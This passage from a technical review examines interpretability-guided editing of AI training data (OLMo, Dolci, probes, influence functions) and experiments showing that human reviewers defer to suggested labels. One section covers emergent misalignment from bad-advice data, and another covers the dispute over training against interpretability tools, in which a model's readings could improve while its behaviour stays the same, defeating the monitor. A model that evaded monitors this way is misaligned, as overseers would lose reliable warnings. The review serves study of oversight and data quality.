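where s is the strength of an unwanted concept in the reply and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a concept instead. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this generally increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the improvement in accuracy from preference training. The choice of λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for more refusals, so it is another policy decision that no individual label shows.

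Rejecting one concept can also affect others. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, most remedies also reduced related habits, such as tables and emojis. The narrower problems in Dolci were harder to correct. The best remedy lowered all four problems on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing the questionable fan fiction didn't stop the model from producing more of it after preference training, perhaps because the data for an earlier training stage contained many more similar stories. A reviewer could therefore correct every relevant label in Dolci without eliminating the behaviour.

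In its own account, published in September 2026, Ai2 accepts that preference training made Olmo more willing to answer harmful requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals, and says that Goodfire traced part of this to individual pairs. Ai2 attributes the success to its open release of the replies, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. The account covers Goodfire's experimental edits but doesn't mention a revised version of Dolci or a review of the flagged pairs by Ai2 staff.

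### Other ways to choose the data

Anthropic's persona vectors need even less human input than the OLMo 2 probe. A person names and describes a trait, and software generates the prompts and replies that define its direction. Anthropic tested the method on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M by training models on the examples that scored highest for a trait, the lowest-scoring examples, and random ones. Models trained on high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring examples usually showed less. The pattern held after a language model removed every example that openly showed the trait. This is some of the best evidence that activations can reveal effects a reader would miss, but Anthropic did not test whether correcting the selected data repairs a model.

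When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples from Chatbot Arena, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. Across seven datasets, their method found a small number of readable features that accounted for most of what the labels rewarded. People can therefore choose the criterion after seeing what the data contains, whereas Anthropic's users have to think of the trait first.

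Kowal and colleagues derive the link between probes and influence functions from a formula for how a training example affects a concept's activity:

influence(z) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where f(x) = v · a(x)

Here v is the concept's direction, a(x) is the activation for a test input x, z is a training example, and H and L are the Hessian and the loss, as before. If we drop H and ignore that a parameter change moves activations differently for different inputs, this expression becomes something close to a probe. It reduces roughly to v · [a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)], which is the score Anthropic uses. Xiao and Aranguri use a similar score, with the rejected reply in place of the model's own.

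Kowal and colleagues mixed ordinary examples with four kinds of flawed ones, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model. The full calculation worked better than the simplified methods throughout. The simplest probe method did well when the flawed examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the flaws were mistakes in mathematics and the test measured "evil" answers.

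On real data, the simplest method did best. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the probe ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The safety gain is modest because the harmfulness scores were low to begin with. The result suggests that most of the conversations added little to instruction following.

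*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies similar filtering during reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to reasoning problems. Before every update, a program uses the model's own gradients to check whether learning from each answer would move the model towards a set of reference answers that people prefer, and discards the answers that would not. People set the criterion by choosing the reference answers, but the process gives reviewers no opportunity to look at the discarded answers.

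### The same example can matter to one model and not another

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. After they trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

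All of these examples were bad advice, so a reviewer would have been right to reject any of them, but deleting some of them made the model worse. WildGuard, the safety classifier that reads only text, separated good from bad advice in a mixed dataset almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Filtering by influence still changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. People are probably much better at recognizing a bad example than at estimating its effect on training.

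The influence scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, though scores from other models still helped. A developer who uses a smaller or older model to find suspect examples may therefore miss the ones that matter most to the new model. Using the new model's own activity avoids that problem but makes the process more circular.

### When removing the flagged data changes little

Rosser and Lee, who work outside Goodfire, tested these methods with much less success. They took a partly trained version of OLMo 3, trained it further on about 25,000 examples, and chose seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each tool ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the results with those from removing examples at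 random.

For most behaviours, no tool clearly beat removing training examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid or used similar wording, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the proportion of answers with bold text either. Refusal was the main exception, and the best tools for it were probes and language models that read the text.

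The tools did work when Rosser and Lee planted a clear problem by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| 6,000 at random | 13.9% |
| 6,000 chosen by influence functions | 12.2% |
| 6,000 chosen by comparing activations | 6.1% |
| 6,000 chosen by a probe | 2.7% |
| 6,000 chosen by a language model reading the text | 0% |

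Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired many of the behaviours in earlier training, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any chat data brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced all of them except refusal, although some were weaker. If they are right, no small set of examples is responsible, and a reviewer who corrects the flagged ones doesn't address the cause. The study doesn't contradict the OLMo 2 result, because that result concerned refusals and because the study used a shortened training process with single replies instead of preference pairs. It does suggest refusals are an unusually favourable case.

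### Does behaviour on new prompts break the circle?

Retraining can check a tool's flags without relying on reviewers, who may approve a flag only because they defer to the tool. Xiao and Aranguri tested their retrained models on 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, separate from the 150 that defined the probe, and compared their edits with random deletions. The probe could have failed this test, as similar tools did for Rosser and Lee, so the results provide outside evidence on whether particular data causes a particular behaviour.

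The 120 test requests don't provide an outside check on the choice of behaviour, because they have the same form as the 150 and measure something the researchers had already decided to reduce. If refusing to write satire is a mistake, a model that refuses more often could still score better. Broader tests help only if they cover the area where the behaviour changed. Goodfire found that scores on general tests of flattery barely changed after training on Dolci, even though flattery in answers to physics questions had increased.

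GPT-5-mini scored the replies that defined the probe, screened the test requests and graded the final answers, so if it treats crude humour as toxic, this affects all three steps. That can't fully explain the probe's success, because the rival ranking also came from GPT-5-mini and still did worse on the largest edits. But people might not see the same improvement. Bhalla and colleagues avoided the problem for formatting by having a program count bold text and tables. For harmful or satirical replies, the closest equivalent would be to have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

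### The dispute over training on interpretability

Goodfire also wants to use interpretability tools to guide training directly, and critics object that this could ruin the tools. If developers train a model to improve a tool's reading, the reading may improve without the behaviour changing, and the tool would then no longer give a reliable warning. The opening post of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, argues that training against a tool in this way eventually degrades any interpretability technique. One participant adds that selecting which parts of a training update to apply would help only if developers could interpret all the parts correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would move into the parts they don't understand.

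Thomas McGrath had addressed this concern in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the February 2026 essay that prompted the discussion. He agrees that simple versions of the idea fail, but reports that modified ones have worked. In Goodfire's work on invented facts, the probe read a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter, and could still detect inventions in the trained model after extensive reinforcement learning. McGrath also suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. He acknowledges that both sets might fail together, because most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information. He calls such solutions "currently hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before use on a leading model.

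Experiments by Bhalla and colleagues partly support the critics. When the researchers shifted activations during training to increase refusals, the refusal direction they used became less effective at controlling the trained model. Recalculating the direction from the new model only partly solved the problem. Applying the shift to the rejected replies preserved the direction better, which fits McGrath's view that the details matter.

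The objection applies less directly to editing labels. Xiao and Aranguri's probe read a fixed checkpoint once, and training never rewarded the model for lowering the probe's score. But removing everything a probe flags leaves behind the harmful pairs it can't detect, much like the 38 learned errors in the 1,000-label example. A low probe score on the edited dataset is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean, so the developer needs a different method to check it.

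Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It is building its data-editing techniques into Silico, a product for developers. It recently raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with two of the company's leaders. The research community is also small. Aranguri and Kowal both worked on *Anatomy of Post-Training*, and Paulo and Jaburi worked on both *Concept Influence* and the study of bad advice. However, outsiders can check much of the work on OLMo and Dolci, because Ai2 has published the training pairs and Xiao and Aranguri link to all ten pairs they describe.

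## Randomized experiments in which people review suggested labels

Nobody reviewed the label swaps in the OLMo 2 experiment, but other researchers have tested how suggestions affect reviewers. They show some people an example with a suggested label and others the same example without one, then compare the answers. If people are assigned to the two groups at random, any large difference is probably due to the suggestion.

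The suggestions in these experiments mostly came from prompted language models, software that analyses grammar, or researchers who wrote the answers themselves and presented them as AI output. None came from probes, sparse autoencoders or training-data attribution. The results therefore show how people treat a suggested label, but not whether they would trust it more if they knew it came from a model's internal activity.

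### How GPT-4's suggestions changed a majority vote

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded conversations. (The number is 350 in the abstract of the published version.) In the main test, the workers read 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers discussed the Covid-19 pandemic and whether to get vaccinated. They chose from 20 labels that community workers had written, such as "Family & Friends" for the influence of relatives on a health decision. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

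A control group worked without suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text under the excerpt, and a third saw the same line with a note that the labels came from AI. For a fourth group, the form had GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The researchers then calculated, for each excerpt,

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A|

where A is the set of labels that GPT-4 suggested and H is the set that the workers' vote produced. An overlap of 40% means that the workers also gave 40% of GPT-4's labels.

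| Votes needed for a label to count | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous votes. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had a smaller effect, with 65% overlap on a simple majority.

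The suggestions didn't save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about the quality of the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt that they understood the community better.

The workers also kept reading the excerpts. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions to check basic understanding, and workers failed about 12% of them, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers in an earlier test, so a worker could pass them and still defer to GPT-4 on every difficult excerpt.

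The change was large enough to affect what a reader would conclude from the conversations. Without suggestions, the majority found four excerpts in which a speaker based a vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's labels shown as text, it found 19. A health department might decide to publish more statistics after seeing the second set of labels, but would have little reason to after seeing the first.

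### Why agreement and model scores both rise

Developers often use human labels as an answer key for testing a model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines the proportion of the model's labels that appear in the answer key with the proportion of the answer key's labels that the model found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores came from the change in answer key.

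A calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model and two reviewers each get about 80% of yes-or-no labels right, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose each reviewer sees the model's suggestions and approves a random half of them without thinking.

| | Blind labels | Half approved without thinking |
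|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between the reviewers | 68% | 76% |
| Model's measured accuracy | 68% | 84% |

The reviewers are no more accurate than before, but they agree more often because they sometimes copy the same source. The model also appears to improve by 16 points. Its true accuracy is 80%, which the blind labels understate and the reviewed labels overstate. As in discrepant analysis, the output of the system being tested influences the answers used to test it.

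High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the data is good if they all saw the same suggestion. Agreement is normally a good sign because people who work separately are unlikely to make the same random mistakes, but a shared suggestion can lead them all to the same mistake. Adding more reviewers doesn't help, since a majority of five can be as dependent on the model as one person.

### Why the experiment can't show that the labels got worse

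GPT-4's suggestions clearly changed the labels, but they may have improved them. A worker who has to consider 20 labels for every excerpt will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. For example, in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", and a language model caught it. The omission was visible because the project shows people the model's answer only after they have given their own.

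In the New York conversations, the control group's labels are a poor standard for judging which explanation is right. Workers in a preliminary test had only low to medium agreement, depending on the label. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness and some from reasonable differences in interpretation. If a speaker mentions a sister who reacted badly to a vaccine, one reader may label this as family influence and another as evidence. The experiment therefore shows that people's labels moved towards GPT-4's, but we would need an agreed definition of each label to judge whether they moved away from the truth.

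The same difficulty applies to the preference pairs about satire in OLMo 2's training data. If reviewers who see a proposal to swap a pair's labels choose the swapped labels more often than reviewers who don't see it, the proposal has influenced them. Whether it has misled them depends on the developer's policy on satire.

### Earlier experiments with grammar software

Linguists build collections of sentences in which every word has a grammatical label. Since the early 1990s, they have often saved time by correcting a program's labels instead of labelling from scratch. The original evidence for this approach came from the project behind the Penn Treebank, a widely used English collection, where labelling by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's labels and produced an error rate about 50% higher.

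Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, looked for hidden drawbacks of giving annotators suggested labels. Two annotators labeled each word's part of speech, first without help and later by correcting a program's labels for the same sentences. A good program had labeled half of the sentences, and a poor one had labeled the rest.

| Accuracy of the program | Annotator 1, without and with suggestions | Annotator 2, without and with suggestions |
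|---|---|---|
| 96.4% | 98.4% and 98.2% | 94.1% and 97.1% |
| 81.6% | 98.1% and 95.8% | 94.6% and 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both programs, while the more accurate one got noticeably worse with the poor program. Fort and Sagot say the new errors were so obvious that they must have come from a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions. Two people are too few to generalize from, and practice on the same sentences may have helped them the second time.

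The good program barely changed the first annotator's accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistakes they made. Their mistakes were scattered when they worked alone, but with suggestions they repeatedly marked past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program also tended to make. An accuracy score would not show this change, even though consistent mistakes are worse for training than scattered ones.

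Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, ran a more careful test with five students who had spent months doing such work. For each of 360 sentences, the researchers randomly assigned the students different jobs. One labelled the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of the parser Turbo, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. Nobody correcting a sentence knew whether a person or a program had labelled it. The researchers used the three sets of corrected labels as separate answer keys and scored both parsers against each.

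| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, corrected by a person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers tie on the human answer key, but each scores more than three points higher than the other on the key made by correcting its own output. A developer who used only one of the corrected keys would wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that one parser was better. Each parser also scores higher on the other parser's key than on the human key, which suggests that the students approved some answers that both parsers gave but an unaided person wouldn't have given.

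The fifth student then judged the disagreements between the answer keys, again without knowing where each answer came from. The judges preferred the human-based answer in 57–64% of cases. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the preference rose to 74–85%, so most of those approvals were probably mistakes. When both parsers had given the approved answer, the preference fell to 52–58%, close to even. Approval was therefore much easier to justify when a second parser agreed, although both parsers had learned from the same data and could share its errors.

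*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found no such loss of quality. Four annotators worked on Czech sentences with and without a parser's suggestions, and never saw the same text twice. On the strictest measure, they were 94.5% accurate with suggestions and 94.3% without, a difference well within the margin of error. The parser was about 91% accurate on this kind of text, compared with 82% for the parsers that Berzak and colleagues used on essays by learners of English. The two results are compatible if people correct some errors and copy others, because a better parser gives them fewer errors to copy.

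### Which wrong suggestions do people catch?

*Bias in the Loop* used a task with one correct answer for each question, unlike the grammar task, where students had to interpret the rules even though they were detailed. Its 2,784 participants looked at tables from company reports and checked a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that was presented as "according to the AI". The researchers, not an AI, had written the suggestions and planted errors modelled on those that language models make in this task.

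| Error in the suggested figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that breaks a rule about what counts | 31% |

People caught most errors that they could find by comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch the third kind, they had to understand the definitions, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. Most people missed these errors even though the rules were on the screen. A wrong suggestion about a preference pair would usually resemble the third kind, since the reviewer has to apply a policy to the replies and can't look up the answer.

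The researchers also randomly varied three features of the task:

- **Extra work.** Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% in this group and 66% in the other, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.
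- **Early errors.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on the next seven answers, which were the ones that counted.
- **A bonus.** Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate 10%. This also had no clear effect.

Paying people to be careful may therefore achieve little if they don't understand the rules. The bonus was also small, and most participants had no chance of getting it.

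Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus or the early errors. Some participants had completed a survey of these attitudes a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers didn't randomly assign these attitudes, so something else about sceptical people could explain the result.

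The design also favours sceptical reviewers, because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions than other people but also rejects 5 points more of the right ones. In this experiment, the sceptic would be about 3.6 points more accurate (4/7 × 10 − 3/7 × 5). With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same person would be about 4.3 points less accurate. A developer should estimate how often the tool is wrong before selecting sceptical reviewers.

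The researchers acknowledge that the experiment had no comparison group working without suggestions, so it's unclear how far the suggestions caused the mistakes. People who missed a broken rule may have deferred to the supposed AI, or they may have misunderstood the rule and would have chosen the same figure alone. The results for one table support the second explanation. The suggested figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Those who rejected it can't have been deferring to the AI.

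### Do experts resist?

Online workers may know little about the subject and have little reason to dispute a machine's labels. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) instead studied four experts in international policy, who assigned 20 topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen.

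Agreement between the experts and GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It rose for all four interviews, by between 0.09 and 0.48. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one who was interrupted. Choi and colleagues attribute the change in agreement to anchoring. They report an extremely small probability that it arose by chance, but their calculation treats 176 paragraphs as independent evidence when they came from only four people. Like the New York conversations, the interviews had no correct answers to compare the labels against, so it is unclear whether the suggestions made the labels worse.

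In an earlier stage of the study, four experts set the criterion itself, the list of topics. Two drew up a list after seeing GPT-4's, and two worked without it. The first pair finished with 12 topics, mostly GPT-4's, and the second pair with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which took up only about 6% of the interviews but which the experts firmly defended. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, the topic might never have come up, and checking individual labels later would not have revealed that it was missing.

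*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence because its task had an answer key. Eighteen clinicians spent about eight hours each reading medical notes, marking every phrase that named a medical concept, and choosing a label for each from more than 400,000 options. Levy and colleagues call them domain experts, although 14 of the 18 were still in medical school.

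In the first stage, the clinicians marked the phrases themselves, and the software then offered some of them a list of ten labels. When the software had failed to find the right label, they noticed and searched further in 82–85% of cases. The researchers also removed the right label from some lists where the software had found it. The clinicians, who had learned when to expect a good list, then searched only 73% of the time, and they found and correctly labelled 53% of these concepts, compared with 76% in the other groups.

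In the second stage, the software marked phrases and filled in labels for most of the clinicians before they began. These clinicians accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions. The typical clinician also accepted 17% of the suggestions that marked the right phrase but gave it the wrong label, with individual rates ranging from 8% to 58%. The person at 58% had been more accurate than average in the first stage, so accuracy without suggestions didn't guarantee careful review. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as the label for a patient's persistent cough.

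For one group of clinicians, the software also marked phrases that shouldn't have been marked, and the clinicians kept a third of those marks. One mark ran across the end of a sentence into the next. Two of the five clinicians kept it, and nobody in the other groups marked that phrase. This comparison shows that the suggestion caused the mistake, which the emissions experiment couldn't show.

Clinicians who saw suggestions elsewhere in a note also marked fewer of the phrases that the software had missed, finding 58% of them, compared with 74% for clinicians who saw no suggestions. The clinicians all believed that the suggestions had made the remaining phrases easier to find. Overall, the suggestions slightly increased the number of correct labels, because clinicians working without them overlooked some common concepts. But the labels lost were mostly for rarer and more complicated concepts,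 from which a new model would have learned most.

In the 1,000-label example, the perfect reviewer had no chance to find the unflagged errors. In the study by Levy and colleagues, participants saw the whole note and could add anything, but they still concentrated on what the software had marked.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 80% and 20% of the time. Experience made the drop in accuracy considerably smaller but didn't eliminate it. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

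*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with and without simulated recommendations. They chose less accurately after a wrong recommendation than after a right one or none at all, and the recommendations didn't improve their accuracy overall. The clinicians rated the wrong recommendations as less helpful but were still influenced by them.

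Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult the AI. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower at diagnosing fictitious patients than those with an error-free version.

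Experts can also be too reluctant to accept a suggestion. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the oesophagus and gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with their first answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

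*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews the wider literature and reports that expertise had mixed effects on clinicians' actions across ten studies. Of 17 studies of performance, nine found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. A developer can't assume that hiring specialists will solve the problem, though specialists are still more likely to know the right answer.

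Some people do stay independent of the model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice in which a chatbot prepared information for specialists. The researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors don't seem to have simply copied it. However, this test would miss occasional deference to a wrong suggestion if the doctors otherwise agreed with the chatbot for good reasons. In a much smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's labels for 40 short texts. Removing the labels lowered agreement only slightly but made the work take about 50% longer.

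### Telling justified agreement from rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a suggestion without making a judgement that could have led to rejection. When the tool is right, rubber-stamping and careful review are both recorded as approval. To tell them apart, a developer has to compare how reviewers label the examples the tool got wrong with how they would have labelled them without seeing its suggestions.

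Let b be the reviewers' accuracy when they work blind, r their accuracy when they see a right suggestion, and w their accuracy when they see a wrong one. If the tool is right with probability p, and the examples it gets wrong are no harder for people than the others, suggestions change the reviewers' accuracy by

p × (r − b) − (1 − p) × (b − w)

The first part is the benefit of right suggestions and the second is the harm from wrong ones. Suppose b is 80%, r is 95% and w is 50%. Suggestions from a tool that is right 90% of the time would then raise accuracy by 10.5 points. In the 1,000-label example, only 53% of the flags were right, so that tool's suggestions would make the same reviewers about 6 points less accurate on the flagged examples than they would be without suggestions. Suggestions break even when the tool is right two thirds of the time.

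These quantities show why some familiar statistics are poor measures of rubber-stamping. The acceptance rate combines r, w and p. Agreement between reviewers can rise while their accuracy stays the same, and Schroeder and colleagues found that confidence rises too. Self-reports are unreliable, since the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study didn't notice that they were marking fewer phrases. Time is also ambiguous. Some clinicians approved suggestions in under a second, and faster clinicians tended to make more errors, but participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong.

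Other measurements separate the two more directly:

| Measurement | Sign of rubber-stamping | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind labels for the same examples | People give a wrong answer much more often if they have seen it suggested | Levy and colleagues |
| Planted wrong suggestions | People accept right and wrong suggestions at similar rates | *Bias in the Loop*, Levy and colleagues |
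| Suggestions from two tools | Each tool scores best against the people who saw its output | Berzak and colleagues |
| Judges who don't know the source | Judges often reject the suggestions that reviewers approved | Berzak and colleagues |
| Answers before and after a suggestion | Right answers become wrong after a wrong suggestion | *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* |

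All three methods have weaknesses. Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than real ones, and a developer who planted only mistyped digits in the emissions tables would have concluded that reviewers were very careful. Asking reviewers for an answer before they see the suggestion commits them to a view, so they may act more independently than they would in ordinary review. Independent judges cost more, and they can miss the same errors as the reviewers if they had the same training.

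Comparing two tools is especially useful when nobody knows which label is right. GPT-4 and Llama labeled the New York conversations fairly differently, with an F1 of 0.62 between them, yet each scored 0.79 against the workers who had seen its suggestions. The workers may have followed whichever model they saw, or both models may have helped them reach the same better answers. Scoring each model against the workers who saw the other model's suggestions would help distinguish these explanations.

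A developer could use a similar test on interpretability flags. A reviewer of the mocking-poem pair sees both the existing label and the proposed swap, and either could anchor their judgment. The developer could randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The first would see a recommendation to swap the labels, the second a recommendation to keep them, and the third only the two replies, with no labels. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer the refusal, the recommendation accounts for the 40-point difference, regardless of which policy on satire is right. Comparing both with the third group would show whether one recommendation had more influence than the other.

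## Experiments that show the reviewer an explanation as well as a label

A review screen can give a reason for the suggested label, such as highlighted words or a few sentences from a language model. The reason may help a reviewer notice a wrong suggestion, or it may make the wrong suggestion more convincing. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

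### Feature attributions in a live annotation loop

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that closely resembles the cycle of flagging, review and retraining. The model chose the examples, each prediction came with a feature attribution, a person supplied the label, and the model retrained after every answer. CAIPI works similarly, but its tests used a simulated reviewer.

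The 36 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read profiles from a US census survey, with details such as age, occupation and education, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. They first practised on 20 profiles and saw the right answers. They could also consult a document that listed how often people with each trait earned more than $80,000.

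The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups of 12. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the model's predictions, and the last saw the predictions with a bar chart of the five traits that had affected each one most. The model added up a contribution from every trait:

score = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the person's value for trait j, βⱼ is the weight the model learned for that trait, and β₀ is a baseline, which was negative because most people earn less than $80,000. The model predicts more than $80,000 when the score is positive. Each bar showed one product, βⱼxⱼ, so the chart showed the largest terms in the score exactly. LIME and similar tools only approximate a model's reasoning, but inaccurate attributions can't explain any harm from this chart.

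Each participant labelled 20 profiles for an early model, which had learned from two examples and was 50–55% accurate, and 20 for a late model, which had learned from about 200 correct labels. The algorithm always chose the profile the model was least certain about.

| | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the early model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
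| Agreement with the late model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy of the workers' labels, early model | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy of the workers' labels, late model | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy of the early model after retraining | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy of the late model after retraining | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

The workers in the first group never saw a prediction, so their agreement with the model is the baseline. Agreement was higher among workers who saw predictions and higher still among those who also saw explanations, but the accuracy of the labels did not increase steadily across the groups.

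The effect of explanations also varied with how well each worker knew the task, which the averages don't show. Ghai and colleagues measured this knowledge with the practice scores. Compared with predictions alone, explanations made labels more accurate among workers who knew the task well and less accurate among the others. The less knowledgeable workers also agreed with more of the model's wrong predictions. This is probably because people can only notice that a chart looks wrong if they have some idea of what it should look like. One worker objected, "Too much weight put into being married", but a person who doesn't know how marriage relates to income in the survey couldn't judge that.

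The workers who saw explanations rated their trust in the early model at 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the late model. Yet they agreed with the early model's predictions more often than either of the other groups did. A developer who only asked reviewers how much they trusted the tool could therefore miss its influence on their labels.

### How much 36 people can show

Twelve workers with 20 profiles each produce 240 labels, so the agreement rates of 62.9% and 58.3% correspond to 151 and 140 labels, a difference of less than one label per worker. Even if we treat all the labels as independent, the margin of error on this 4.6-percentage-point gap is about 9 points either way, so explanations could have done anything from lowering agreement by 4 points to raising it by 13. A study would need about 90 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.6 points,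 and probably more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The result about task knowledge has more statistical support (p = 0.03 for label accuracy and p = 0.05 for agreement with wrong predictions). But splitting a group of 12 by knowledge leaves only about six people of each kind. The researchers also examined three personal traits and several outcomes, so one or two results of this strength could have arisen by chance. The pattern is plausible but needs a larger study.

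The retrained models did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is weak evidence that the labels were harmless, especially for the late model. After 200 correct labels, another 20 changed its average accuracy by at most 0.2 points in any group, so even poor labels might have had no visible effect.

### Explanations written by language models

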